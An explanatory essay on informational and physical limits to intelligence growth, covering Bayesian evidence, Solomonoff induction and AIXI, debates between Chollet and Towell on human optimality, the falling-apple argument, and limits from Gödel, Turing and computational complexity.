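# Physical and Informational Limits on the Growth of Intelligence

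## The possible limits on intelligence and how they are measured

Two kinds of limit constrain the growth of intelligence in people and machines. Informational limits exist because evidence supports only some conclusions, and good reasoning cannot supply facts that nobody has observed. Physical limits exist because all thinking happens in a brain or a computer, which needs time, space and energy. Research on these limits draws on learning theory, physics, computer science and neuroscience.

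Much of the interest in these limits comes from a forecast about AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that most researchers expect such growth to level off. Where it levels off depends on ceilings, which are levels that quantities such as ability or computing speed cannot pass. The distance between a present level, human or machine, and a ceiling is called the headroom.

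### Three sources of growth

Imagine an agent that makes no reasoning errors and knows every available fact. It may still be unable to tell which of two untested drugs will work better in people, because the answer depends on biology that no one has measured. The rules of chess give it all the facts it needs to find the best first move, but following every line of play to the end of the game would take far too many steps. It can translate a contract perfectly, but it could still become a thousand times faster or translate a thousand contracts at once.

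An agent can grow by inferring more from the same facts, by gathering more facts, or through more or faster computation. Inference and computation are easy to confuse. A doctor who misreads test statistics can improve by learning a better method, without extra brainpower. The chess player above already has the right method but lacks the time to carry it out. Theorists therefore often work with an ideal reasoner, a hypothetical agent that has unlimited computation and draws every justified conclusion from its evidence. Such an agent can learn only from new facts. Real brains and computers have imperfect methods and limited computing power, so they can grow in all three ways.

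### Two meanings of intelligence

Whether intelligence has a ceiling depends partly on what "intelligence" means. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) identifies two ideas in the many definitions from psychology and computer science. One is that intelligence is skill across a range of tasks, and the other is that it is the ability to acquire skill. Chollet prefers the second because a developer can produce skill at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. A closely related term, sample efficiency, refers to how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.

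Skill and learning efficiency can have different limits. Suppose a learner has to estimate how often a bent coin lands heads. If the coin is not far from fair and the learner knows nothing else about it, even the best estimate from 100 tosses will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. A learner that achieves this cannot become more efficient, but its skill at predicting the coin can still improve with more data, because 10,000 tosses would cut the typical error to about half a point. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, skill soon reaches its limit because perfect play is easy to learn, but one learner may need far fewer practice games than another to get there.

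The best-known formal measure of skill across all tasks is the Legg–Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over every environment that a computer program could describe, giving more weight to simpler ones. Marcus Hutter (2012) points out in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that this score runs from zero to one and that a theoretical agent called AIXI scores highest. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so real agents can only approach its score. Because AIXI is a learning method, the Google DeepMind researchers Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) say in *From AGI to ASI* that the fair comparison is between AIXI and the procedure that trains a language model, and that a finished model should be compared with a version of AIXI that has seen the same training data.

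None of this shows where people fall on the scale. Hutter doubts that humans are already close to the best possible but says he cannot rule it out. Chollet wrote in 2019 that there was no prior reason to treat human efficiency as the upper bound. But he has since described intelligence as a ratio with an "optimality bound", a view that Alex Towell disputes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*.

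### Thinking faster and thinking better

Hutter separates speed from intelligence with a thought experiment about an agent and its surroundings. If both speed up by the same factor, nothing changes from the inside. If only the surroundings speed up, the agent has more information for each decision but less time to think it over. If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each observation. That should improve its decisions, although Hutter suspects that there may be a limit to how much an agent can work out from a limited amount of information.

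The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction in his book *Superintelligence*, which uses the term for AI that far exceeds people, including large groups of experts, at nearly all cognitive tasks. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 5*, a speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster; a collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds; and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. The guide compares this to baking, where a better baker might work faster, make more cakes, or make better ones. Speed and numbers are easy to multiply by ten, but it is far from obvious what ten times the quality would mean.

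Hutter illustrates the difference between quality and speed by comparing species. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, but not because they think faster. A dog whose brain ran a thousand times faster would presumably still not learn algebra. In machines, speed and quality are harder to separate. Many search and planning programs give better answers the longer they run, so a faster computer can produce better decisions within the same deadline. On other tasks, extra speed only produces the same answers sooner.

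Digital systems also have advantages that do not depend on deeper insight. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind list faster input and output, larger working memory, exact copying of a system and everything it has learned, and direct sharing of experience between copies. All of these grow with computing power. They are the main reason the group thinks AI is unlikely to stop near human level, at least where many copies work together.

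### Six places where growth could stop

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling at which an AI's ability or efficiency might level off:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn new facts. It could lose a game that starts from a bad enough position, and it might be unable to predict chaotic systems or the choices of other agents.
- **Intelligence per unit of resource.** With the best possible hardware and algorithms, a civilization around one star still has only that star's matter and energy. The galaxy has some 200 billion stars, but expansion to them would be slow.
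- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physical law allows.
- **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may make much poorer use of a given amount of computation than some other design would.
- **Training data.** Existing data leave out much of what people know, especially knowledge that is hard to put into words or that depends on context.
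- **Early stalling.** The first AI in the chain may have flaws that stop progress before any of the other ceilings comes into play.

The limits of intelligence itself apply to every agent. Other limits depend on the available resources, machines and data, and some of them could stop growth much sooner. Ord warns that discussions of an intelligence explosion sometimes assume it would continue until it reached perfect rationality. If an explosion can stall earlier, two that begin from different systems might end at different levels of intelligence.

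Genewein and colleagues describe several outer limits. No signal travels faster than light. Experiments on living things or economies run in real time unless someone can simulate them accurately. Measurements have finite precision, some problems take too many steps to solve in practice, and no algorithm can solve certain others. The DeepMind group concedes that such limits rarely settle practical questions, such as whether a superintelligence could cure ageing.

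### Units for information and computation

Information and computation both have clear units. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. Twenty bits are enough to pick out one item from about a million, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying 3.1 by 2.7, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so an increase from a thousand FLOP/s to a million is three orders of magnitude.

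Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. A laboratory that doubles its chips and finds an algorithm that gets the same result in a third of the steps has six times the effective compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar currently rises about 1.5-fold each year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth in effective compute a year. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

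The software factor is less reliable than the multiplication suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces 88% of the estimated efficiency gain between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the move from an older network design to the transformer, and a new balance between model size and amount of training data. Both gains depend on how much compute a developer uses, so a small laboratory and a large one can adopt the same ideas and get different multipliers.

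### Why ability has no agreed unit

Ability has no unit of measurement comparable to the FLOP. Ord uses chess to illustrate the problem. The Elo system gives each player a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. It rests on the simpler Bradley-Terry model, in which each player has a strength and the odds of winning are the ratio of the two strengths. An Elo rating is the logarithm of that strength, scaled so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

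Suppose a chess program gains 100 Elo points every year. Its Elo rating rises in a straight line, while its strength, measured from the same games, grows exponentially, by about 1.8-fold each year and tenfold every four years. Real chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, and Ord observes that a headline writer could just as well call their progress exponential.

General measures of AI have the same problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) presents a statistical method for putting models and tests on one numerical scale, even when the models have not all taken the same tests. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index of this kind. The index has no maximum and its numbers are arbitrary, since Epoch chose to set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Another group, METR, reports a "time horizon", the length of task that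 a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. When the index launched, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, steady gains on the index correspond to exponential growth in the time horizon, and the 20 points between the two models correspond to a 16-fold increase.

Epoch AI maintains that equal steps on its index should be equally impressive. The 2026 essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that the steps look equal only because the statistical model assumes a particular curve linking ability to test scores, and that other curves fit about as well. Time horizons are no better as measures of the amount of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If these figures measured amounts of ability, that single update would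 be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. The objection is persuasive about the size of each step, but it leaves the order of the models largely intact, so one can still say which of two models is better, and often whether either beats a human expert.

The choice of scale can make a ceiling appear or disappear. A system whose reliability rises from 99% to 99.9% to 99.99% is approaching a maximum of 100%. But its average number of tasks between failures rises from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000, and that number has no maximum. Ord uses this kind of case to show that a measure can reach infinity without anything strange happening in the world. Hutter makes the same point with a score I that cannot exceed one. If I is replaced by 1/(1 − I), the new score grows without bound as I approaches one. He thinks the original scale is usually the more sensible guide, but allows that among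 near-perfect rivals a tiny lead might decide who survives or holds power.

A tenfold rise in effective compute does not necessarily produce a tenfold rise in ability. Genewein and colleagues describe two extremes. If each equal gain in ability requires ten times as much compute as the one before, a ten-billion-fold increase in compute yields only ten such gains. If ability grows in proportion to compute, it also rises ten-billion-fold. They say that no one can yet give a definitive answer about how ability grows with compute. Ord adds that even unlimited effective compute might leave today's kinds of AI weak in fields where answers can't be graded cleanly and automatically. Researchers can therefore quantify the headroom in computing speed or energy use, but they have to judge the headroom in ability task by task.

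### What each kind of evidence can show

Learning theory proves limits on what an ideal reasoner could learn from given evidence. Mathematics and board games show what computation can achieve without new evidence, since the axioms or rules already contain every relevant fact. Training experiments show how current systems perform when data are scarce, though better learners might perform differently. Forecasting records and laboratory work help show where progress requires new measurements or better reasoning. Physical theory sets limits on any computer, and measurements of brains and chips show how far they are from those limits. Work on quantum computers shows which problems they could solve in fewer steps than conventional computers. Researchers use growth models and expert judgement to estimate when any of these limits would start to slow progress, and these methods depend most heavily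 on assumptions.

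## What learning theory says an ideal reasoner can extract from limited evidence

Learning theory studies how much data a learner needs before it can trust its conclusions. Suppose a coin is either fair or bent so that it lands heads 60% of the time, and both possibilities are initially equally likely. An ideal reasoner follows Bayes' rule. After each flip, it multiplies its odds that the coin is bent by the probability of that result for a bent coin divided by the probability for a fair one. Heads multiplies the odds by 1.2 (0.6/0.5), and tails by 0.8 (0.4/0.5). If the coin really is bent, ten flips typically bring six heads and four tails, which raise the odds by a factor of only 1.22. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about 230 flips on average.

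The same calculation is shorter in bits. One bit of evidence doubles the odds, so odds of 100 to 1 take 6.64 bits, because 2^6.64 is about 100. A flip of the bent coin supplies an average of 0.6 × log₂(1.2) + 0.4 × log₂(0.8) ≈ 0.029 bits, so reaching those odds takes roughly 6.64 / 0.029 ≈ 230 flips. The statisticians Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other method with the same error rates needs fewer flips on average, so a faster or more ingenious reasoner could not lower that average.

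Weak effects take far more data to detect than strong ones. Detecting that a coin is bent takes about 13 flips if it lands heads 90% of the time, but about 23,000 if it lands heads 51% of the time. The starting odds matter too. If only one coin in a thousand is bent, the reasoner needs about ten more bits of evidence, which raises the average for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time to about 570 flips. A reasoner that had watched someone bend the coin would hardly need to flip it. Earlier knowledge can replace new data, and most disputes about how quickly a mind could learn depend on how much it already knows.

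The figure of 0.029 bits is also a saving in storage. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains why, using surprisal, which is −log₂ of the probability that a model gave to a result. Surprisal is the smallest number of bits in which anyone using that model can record the result. Flips of a fair coin take one bit each. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads 60% of the time can record its flips in an average of 0.971 bits each, which saves 0.029. No model can do better for this coin, because the remaining uncertainty is chance. Developers train language models to minimize the average surprisal of the next word or word fragment, so a model that predicts text better can also encode it in fewer bits.

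### Why processing cannot add information

The data processing inequality is the theorem that no calculation on data can reveal more about a fact than the data already contained. Let X be the fact, Y the data, and Z anything computed from Y alone. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average number of bits by which seeing Y reduces uncertainty about X. In this notation, the theorem is I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

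Suppose two number plates leave identical smears in a blurred photograph. Software can draw a sharp picture of either plate, but it cannot tell from the photograph which one was on the car. A list of registered vehicles might settle the matter, but this is consistent with the theorem because the list is extra data. Similarly, a million copies of an AI studying one clinical trial cannot learn more about the drug than the trial's results and their shared background knowledge imply.

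The online essay *Limits to Learning* concludes that data set a fundamental limit on intelligence, whatever it runs on. This is true for facts that can only be learned by observation, but the theorem counts information whether or not anyone can use it. For example, an encrypted message and the public key used to encrypt it often contain enough information to recover the text, but recovering it might take longer than the age of the universe. More computation or a better algorithm could make that information usable without any new data.

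Ingenuity also matters when a reasoner can choose what to measure. Suppose one of 27 coins is heavier than the rest and the only instrument is a balance. Comparing the coins in pairs can take 13 weighings, but a better plan takes three. The first weighing compares nine coins with nine others and leaves nine off, which narrows the candidates to nine. The next two weighings divide the remaining candidates the same way, leaving three and then one. No plan can guarantee finding the coin in fewer weighings, because a balance has only three possible results, so two weighings can distinguish at most nine cases.

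### Learning without a list of hypotheses

The coin problem comes with a list of two hypotheses, but scientists usually have no such list. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed considering every hypothesis that a computer program can express and favouring those with shorter programs. The length in bits of the shortest program that prints a string is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has very low complexity, and so do the first million digits of π, although they look random. A record of a million fair coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

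Solomonoff induction gives each program a starting weight of 2^−length, so every extra bit halves the weight. As data arrive, programs that predict the data badly lose weight. The method forecasts the next bit by taking a weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

Its total prediction error has a proven limit. Suppose a computable process generates a sequence of bits, and let K be the length of the shortest program for that process. If we square the difference between the method's probability for the next bit and the true probability at each step, the expected total over an unlimited future is at most (ln 2)/2 × K, or about 0.35K. The proof resembles the coin calculation. The true process starts with a weight of at least 2^−K, so the method's total surprisal can never exceed that of the true process by more than K bits. Each wrong probability adds to this excess on average, so the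 total error must be limited too.

For a process with a K of 1,000 bits, the total expected squared error is at most 347. Each error of 0.5 or more adds at least 0.25 to the total, so the expected number of errors that large is below 1,400, however long the sequence continues. But the theorem doesn't restrict when they occur. A sequence might repeat for a billion steps and then change, and even this method would probably not predict the change.

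Nobody can run the full method, but programmers can build limited approximations of it. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a 2026 system without neural networks that searches for the programs that best compress its examples. With 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. A variant recovered known differential equations in physics, the life sciences and business from sparse, noisy measurements. AlexNot uses built-in pattern-matchers to guide its search, because each additional bit of program length doubles the number of candidates and an exhaustive search soon becomes impractical.

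### AIXI as an upper bound

Solomonoff induction only predicts. AIXI extends it to an agent whose actions affect what it observes next. AIXI gives a weight to every computable environment, updates the weights as observations and rewards arrive, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward over its planning period. Genewein and colleagues point out that this rule also determines when AIXI explores. It experiments if the result is likely to bring more reward later, and stops once it is sure enough.

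The Legg–Hutter score uses the same weights. An agent π has the score Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ. K(μ) is the complexity of μ, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in μ, on a scale from zero to one. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much.

AIXI has the highest score almost by definition, because it maximizes the same average that the score measures. But it is not the best agent in every environment. A program built only for chess would beat it at first, since AIXI would have to discover that it was playing chess. Genewein and colleagues say that specialized systems may do better on a given set of benchmarks, and that AIXI is sure to overtake them only as the set becomes very broad. A person with a lifetime's knowledge of the Earth could outperform an AIXI with no experience on tasks there without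 contradicting any theorem.

AIXI is also incomputable, because setting its weights exactly requires knowing which programs ever produce an output, which no algorithm can determine in general. Some algorithms approximate AIXI and improve with more computation. According to Genewein and colleagues, the brute-force versions need very rapidly increasing computation for steady gains in intelligence.

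Complexity also depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language. Switching languages changes complexity by at most the length of a program that translates between them. Theorists often treat this difference as harmless in the long run, but a translator of a few hundred bits would far outweigh the 6.64 bits in the coin problem. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter constructed a reference machine for which AIXI starts out nearly certain that any departure from a fixed routine will end all its rewards. As long as the routine yields reasonably high rewards, AIXI never departs from it and never learns that the belief is false. Leike and Hutter concluded that the Legg–Hutter score is subjective.

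AIXI cannot represent itself either. All its hypotheses are computable environments, and AIXI is not computable, so no hypothesis includes AIXI. It therefore cannot model itself as a machine that somebody could unplug, or reason about a rival that is also an AIXI agent. Genewein and colleagues report that Meulemans and colleagues addressed both problems in 2025 with a version of the theory in which agents are part of the environment and can reason about one another.

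AIXI establishes that a ceiling exists once someone has fixed the tasks, their weights and the language, but it provides no way to measure how far below that ceiling a person is.

### Chollet's ball and Towell's reply

Chollet is more definite about where people stand. In the post about an "optimality bound" that Towell disputes, he writes that raising intelligence is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller, and that once the ball is nearly round, any improvement is marginal. The explainer *chollet general intelligence test* gives his 2019 definition of intelligence as the difficulty of generalizing to a task divided by the sum of the system's initial knowledge and the experience it gained in training. On Towell's reading, Chollet thinks people are already close to the best possible value of this ratio. Machines would still have greater speed and perfect recall, but Chollet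 says people can get most of these advantages from external tools.

Towell agrees that people are near the limit of sample efficiency but denies that this makes them nearly optimal in general. His first argument rests on the no free lunch theorem, which shows that all learning methods do equally well on average over all possible problems, weighted equally. He infers that evolution made people good at the problems their ancestors faced, such as keeping track of about seven companions, and poor at others.

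Chollet had used the same theorem in a 2017 essay to deny that any intelligence is truly general. A commenter in the online discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* replied that by Chollet's definition even AIXI would be "highly specialized" in the problem of being AIXI. The theorem is weak because it assumes that every problem counts equally. Of all possible strings that begin with a thousand zeros, half continue with a one, so if all strings were equally likely, earlier digits would not help predict later ones. The real world is much more regular, and a method that exploits common regularities can be very general in practice. Towell may be right about where people are weak, but that doesn't follow from the theorem.

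Towell's point about working memory is better. He uses the traditional estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, though later estimates are closer to four. Someone can record 500 variables in a notebook but still has to relate them a few at a time, and will miss patterns that appear only in the whole set. His example is protein folding, because a protein's shape depends on many simultaneous interactions. People worked on the problem for decades before the AI system AlphaFold largely solved it.

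AlphaFold shows that machines can combine more information at once than people can, but not that they need less data, because it learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured. Chollet could also reply that AlphaFold is one of the external tools he has in mind. The example therefore weakens his claim that tools make up for human limits, but not his claim about the ratio.

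### Do any measurements place people near the bound?

Neither side measures how far people are from the optimum. Towell cites human scores of about 85% on ARC, the reasoning test that Chollet designed, and much lower scores for AI, but this compares people with machines rather than with an ideal reasoner. Machines have also caught up on the original version of the test, where OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% in December 2024 using a great deal of computation.

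Everyday comparisons have the same flaw. The essay *35 thoughts about agi and 1 about gpt 5* contrasts a teenager, who learns to drive in less than 100 hours, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which have logged millions of hours. But the teenager has also spent years learning to see and move, and inherited a good deal from evolution. Chollet, quoted in Mind Matters (2018), writes that the brain has built-in concepts of a body with grasping hands and movable eyes. Such knowledge belongs in the denominator of his ratio, but nobody knows how many bits it amounts to. The human genome holds about six billion bits, but that figure is far too loose to help.

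Psychologists can compare people directly with an ideal reasoner when they can calculate the right answer. Ward Edwards described an experiment of this kind in 1968. One bag contains 700 red chips and 300 blue ones, and another contains the reverse. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before the next draw. If eight are red and four are blue, the probability that the bag is the mostly red one is 97%. Most people say 70% to 80%. Measured in bits, their answers reflect between a quarter and two fifths of the evidence. Edwards estimated that people need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as a single observation should.

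People do much better in some kinds of perception. Marc Ernst and Martin Banks found in 2002 that people who judged an object's height by sight and touch together weighted the two senses almost exactly as an ideal reasoner with equally noisy senses would. So people are near the bound on some narrow tasks and well below it on others, and no comparable measurement exists for learning in general. This uneven record fits the view of Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who reject a single linear scale of intelligence in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, in patterns unlike those seen in people.

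Other writers argue on general grounds that people are far below the limit. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *My Childhood Role Model* that Einstein and a "village idiot" have brains of nearly the same design, and that the difference between them is tiny on a scale that includes the theoretical optimum. A comment in the discussion *why do people think humans are stupid* argues from evolution that slightly less intelligent hominids never built a civilization, so the species that did probably had close to the minimum intelligence required. These are good reasons not to assume that evolution had reached a peak. But the minimum for civilization might itself be close to the limit of sample efficiency, and neither argument shows whether it is.

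### "That Alien Message" and the falling apple

In the same month, Yudkowsky published the best-known claim about learning from very little data. His essay *That Alien Message* imagines people who discover that they live in a simulation and work out the physics of the world outside from images that arrive slowly. In our own world, he writes, a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. It might guess relativity from a single frame if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

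Solomonoff's theorem lends this some support. Three frames from a basic webcam contain about 22 million bits, at 640 by 480 pixels and 24 bits per pixel, while the equations of fundamental physics are short. But an ideal reasoner of Solomonoff's kind would have relativity on its list of hypotheses before the first frame, because the list includes every computable theory. Its achievement therefore depends on how much weight it gives relativity and how far the frames raise that weight, rather than on having the hypothesis at all.

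In a 2023 post, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, the pseudonymous physicist titotal answered no. Countless possible universes would produce the same three frames, so the frames contain far too little information to identify ours.

A rough calculation supports titotal. Three positions at equal time intervals give a single estimate of the apple's acceleration. Some parabola passes through any three such positions, so the frames cannot be used to test whether the acceleration is constant. Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is far harder. At the Earth's surface, their predictions for a falling object differ by less than one part in a billion, which is less than a nanometre over a fall of one metre. If the image spans a metre in height, each pixel covers about two millimetres. Practically none of the 22 million bits help to choose between the two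 theories, and by the data processing inequality, no amount of thought can add the missing information. The reasoner would have to choose the simpler theory, and which one counts as simpler could depend on its reference machine.

Besides the apple's position, the frames contain clues about light and matter in their shadows, colours and textures, and an ideal reasoner would use all of them. Some readers defend the passage as a description of this unattainable ideal. A real system would have to search for the theories that explain the clues, and without earlier knowledge to guide it, the search could be impossibly long. A system that had read physics textbooks would connect the apple with gravity at once, but it would have learned the theory from the textbooks.

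A weaker version of Yudkowsky's claim is much more plausible. Scientists often have evidence for years before anyone understands what it means. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows, and in 1915 Einstein explained the shift with general relativity. A better reasoner might have found the explanation decades earlier without new observations, although it would still have needed the measurements of Mercury.

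### From ideal reasoners to real machines

Theorems about ideal reasoners are hard to turn into predictions about machines. Solomonoff's guarantee depends on K, the complexity of the process that produces the data, and no algorithm can calculate K in general. Without a value of K for human biology, nobody can use the guarantee to calculate how many experiments a perfect scientist would need to cure a disease.

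Other theorems apply to learners that can run on a computer. Suppose a learner has N hypotheses, one of which is exactly right, and picks any that fits all its randomly drawn examples. To keep its error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough. With a million hypotheses, a 1% error rate and 99% confidence, that is about 1,840 examples. For a neural network with a billion weights of 16 bits each, the formula gives more than a trillion at the same error rate and confidence. Networks of that size often learn useful tasks from far fewer. The formula gives a number that is always enough, which can be vastly more than a particular machine needs on a particular task.

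Bits do not measure how useful information is. A trial that settles whether a drug works supplies at most one bit on that question, but the answer could save thousands of lives. A recording of radio static contains millions of bits that help nobody. A machine that extracted only slightly more information than a person could therefore have a large advantage in one field and none in another.

Today's language models also start with much more than a blank reasoner with a webcam, since their training has already given them a great deal of recorded human knowledge. Genewein and colleagues suggest that this training can be seen as a limited form of universal compression that gets better with scale. They think it might take the present approach as far as superintelligence without meeting a theoretical barrier, though they call the arguments for this neither complete nor conclusive.

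## What mathematics and games show about reasoning without new information

People often learn something important without observing anything new. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. His audience could check the answer by hand in minutes, but Cole said that finding it had taken him "three years of Sundays". Dividing the number by one prime after another would have taken more than ten million divisions.

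By the standards of Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, Cole gained no information. A number determines its prime factors, so anyone who knows the number has no uncertainty left about them. The same is true of every theorem, because it already follows from the axioms. An ideal reasoner would know all of these consequences at once, but a proof lets a person or a computer answer questions they could not answer before.

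### Information that a limited observer can use

Shannon's theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, replace this observer with one that has a fixed computing budget. To describe some data, the observer writes down a model and then whatever the model fails to predict. The total length is:

description length = length of the model + surprisal of the data under the model

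Among the models that run within the budget, one gives the shortest total. The length of that model is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure the observer can learn from them. The remaining surprisal is the time-bounded entropy, which looks like chance to this observer even if it is not.

Suppose a program stretches a secret 256-bit key into a million-bit string. An observer with unlimited computation could try all 2^256 keys, find the right one and predict the whole string. No real computer could do this, and if the program is good, the string will look like a million coin flips. Its time-bounded entropy is then about a million bits and its epiplexity is close to zero. Cryptographers believe such programs exist, but nobody has proved it.

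Data from simple rules can also contain a lot of structure. In Conway's Game of Life, a few rules decide which cells on a grid live or die at each step. An observer with unlimited computing power would run the rules. Finzi and colleagues point out that an observer with limited computing power does better to learn about the objects that emerge, such as gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid. The limited observer's model can therefore contain more structure than the rules that produced the data.

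The group estimates epiplexity by training a neural network and measuring how far and how long its prediction error falls before leveling off. These estimates correlate with how well models perform on later tasks, but the group cautions that high epiplexity does not guarantee usefulness for any particular task.

A follow-up paper, *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), applies the idea to a program that simulates market crises. A learner that sees only the simulated prices can discover a lot about how crises unfold. If it also receives the program's code, the epiplexity of the prices can fall sharply, because the code already describes them. But the code can replace learning only if the learner has enough compute to run it far enough. Similarly, someone who has only read the rules of chess plays badly because they can't work out the consequences of those rules far enough ahead.

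None of this contradicts the data processing inequality, because the computation only makes existing information usable.

### Why no machine finishes reasoning

A machine cannot reach perfect logic by working through every consequence of its axioms, because there are infinitely many. Kurt Gödel found a deeper obstacle in 1931. His incompleteness theorem, in its modern form, is that any consistent list of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and that a computer could generate leaves some statement about whole numbers with neither a proof nor a disproof.

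Gödel assigned a number to every formula and every proof, which turned claims about proofs into claims about numbers. He then constructed a sentence G that is true exactly when the axioms do not prove G. If the axioms proved G, G would be false, so they would have proved a falsehood. Therefore, if the axioms prove only truths, G is true but has no proof from them. Adding G as a new axiom makes G provable, but the same construction then produces another sentence that the longer list of axioms cannot prove.

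Some unprovable statements are ordinary mathematics. In 1944 Reuben Goodstein described a way of repeatedly rewriting a whole number that makes it grow enormously at first, and proved that it always comes back down to zero. If the starting number is 4, the number of steps needed has more than 121 million digits. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that the standard axioms of arithmetic cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, although those of set theory can. A machine using only the arithmetic axioms would therefore need stronger axioms to find a proof, however fast it ran.

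Alan Turing proved a related limit in 1936. He showed that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, stops if H predicts that D will run forever, and runs forever if H predicts that D will stop. H would be wrong about D, so no such H can exist.

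People can still solve the problem for particular programs. Turing machines are simple idealized computers, and among those with five states and two symbols, the longest run that eventually stops takes 47,176,870 steps. An online collaboration proved this in 2024, some 35 years after other researchers had found the machine. But in 2023 Johannes Riebel described a 745-state machine that stops only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but they cannot prove that it does, because by another theorem of Gödel's they cannot prove their own consistency.

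Turing's result also means that no formula can predict how long a statement's proof might have to be. If one could, a machine could determine whether any statement was a theorem by trying every possible proof up to that length. Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no machine can determine this for every statement. A short conjecture may therefore have a proof too long for any computer to store.

Gödel's theorems give no reason to expect machines to stop near human level. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people escape Gödel's limit because they can see that the Gödel sentence G is true. But they can see this only if they know that the axioms are consistent, and a machine that assumed the axioms were consistent could also conclude that G is true.

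### Searches that take too long

Many problems have answers that a machine could certainly find, given enough time. Suppose the organizer of a wedding has to put each of 100 guests in one of two rooms. Each rule names three guests and requires at least one of three placements, such as Ann in the first room, Bob in the second, or Carla in the first. There are 2^100 arrangements, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that checked a billion billion arrangements per second would need about 40,000 years to try them all, and each extra guest would double the time. Checking one arrangement is easy, because the organizer only has to go through the rules.

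Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT. It belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can also solve quickly. Most experts believe that P and NP are different, but the question is still open. If they are the same, there is a fast method for 3-SAT and for every other problem in NP, including the search for a mathematical proof of a given length.

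A large number of possibilities does not by itself make a problem hard. There are 100^98 ways to connect 100 towns with 99 roads so that every town can reach every other. A computer can still find the cheapest way in a fraction of a second by going through the possible roads from cheapest to most expensive and choosing each one that joins two towns with no route between them yet. Even for 3-SAT, the best methods known before 2026 needed about 1.307^n steps for n guests, ignoring smaller factors. For 100 guests, that is about 400 billion steps, which a laptop could carry out in minutes. For 1,000 guests, it is about 10^116 steps.

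The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that we can infer little from computational complexity results about how capable AI could become. The results usually concern exact answers in the worst case, while an AI could settle for a good approximation or choose an easier problem that serves the same purpose. A small advantage over rivals can also be very valuable, even if each further gain requires much more computation.

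Practice largely supports Branwen. Chip designers routinely solve satisfiability problems with millions of variables, because real circuits have regularities that the worst cases lack. In the travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, researchers have found a tour of 1.9 million places around the world that is provably within 0.05% of the shortest possible, so finding the exact answer would bring little further benefit.

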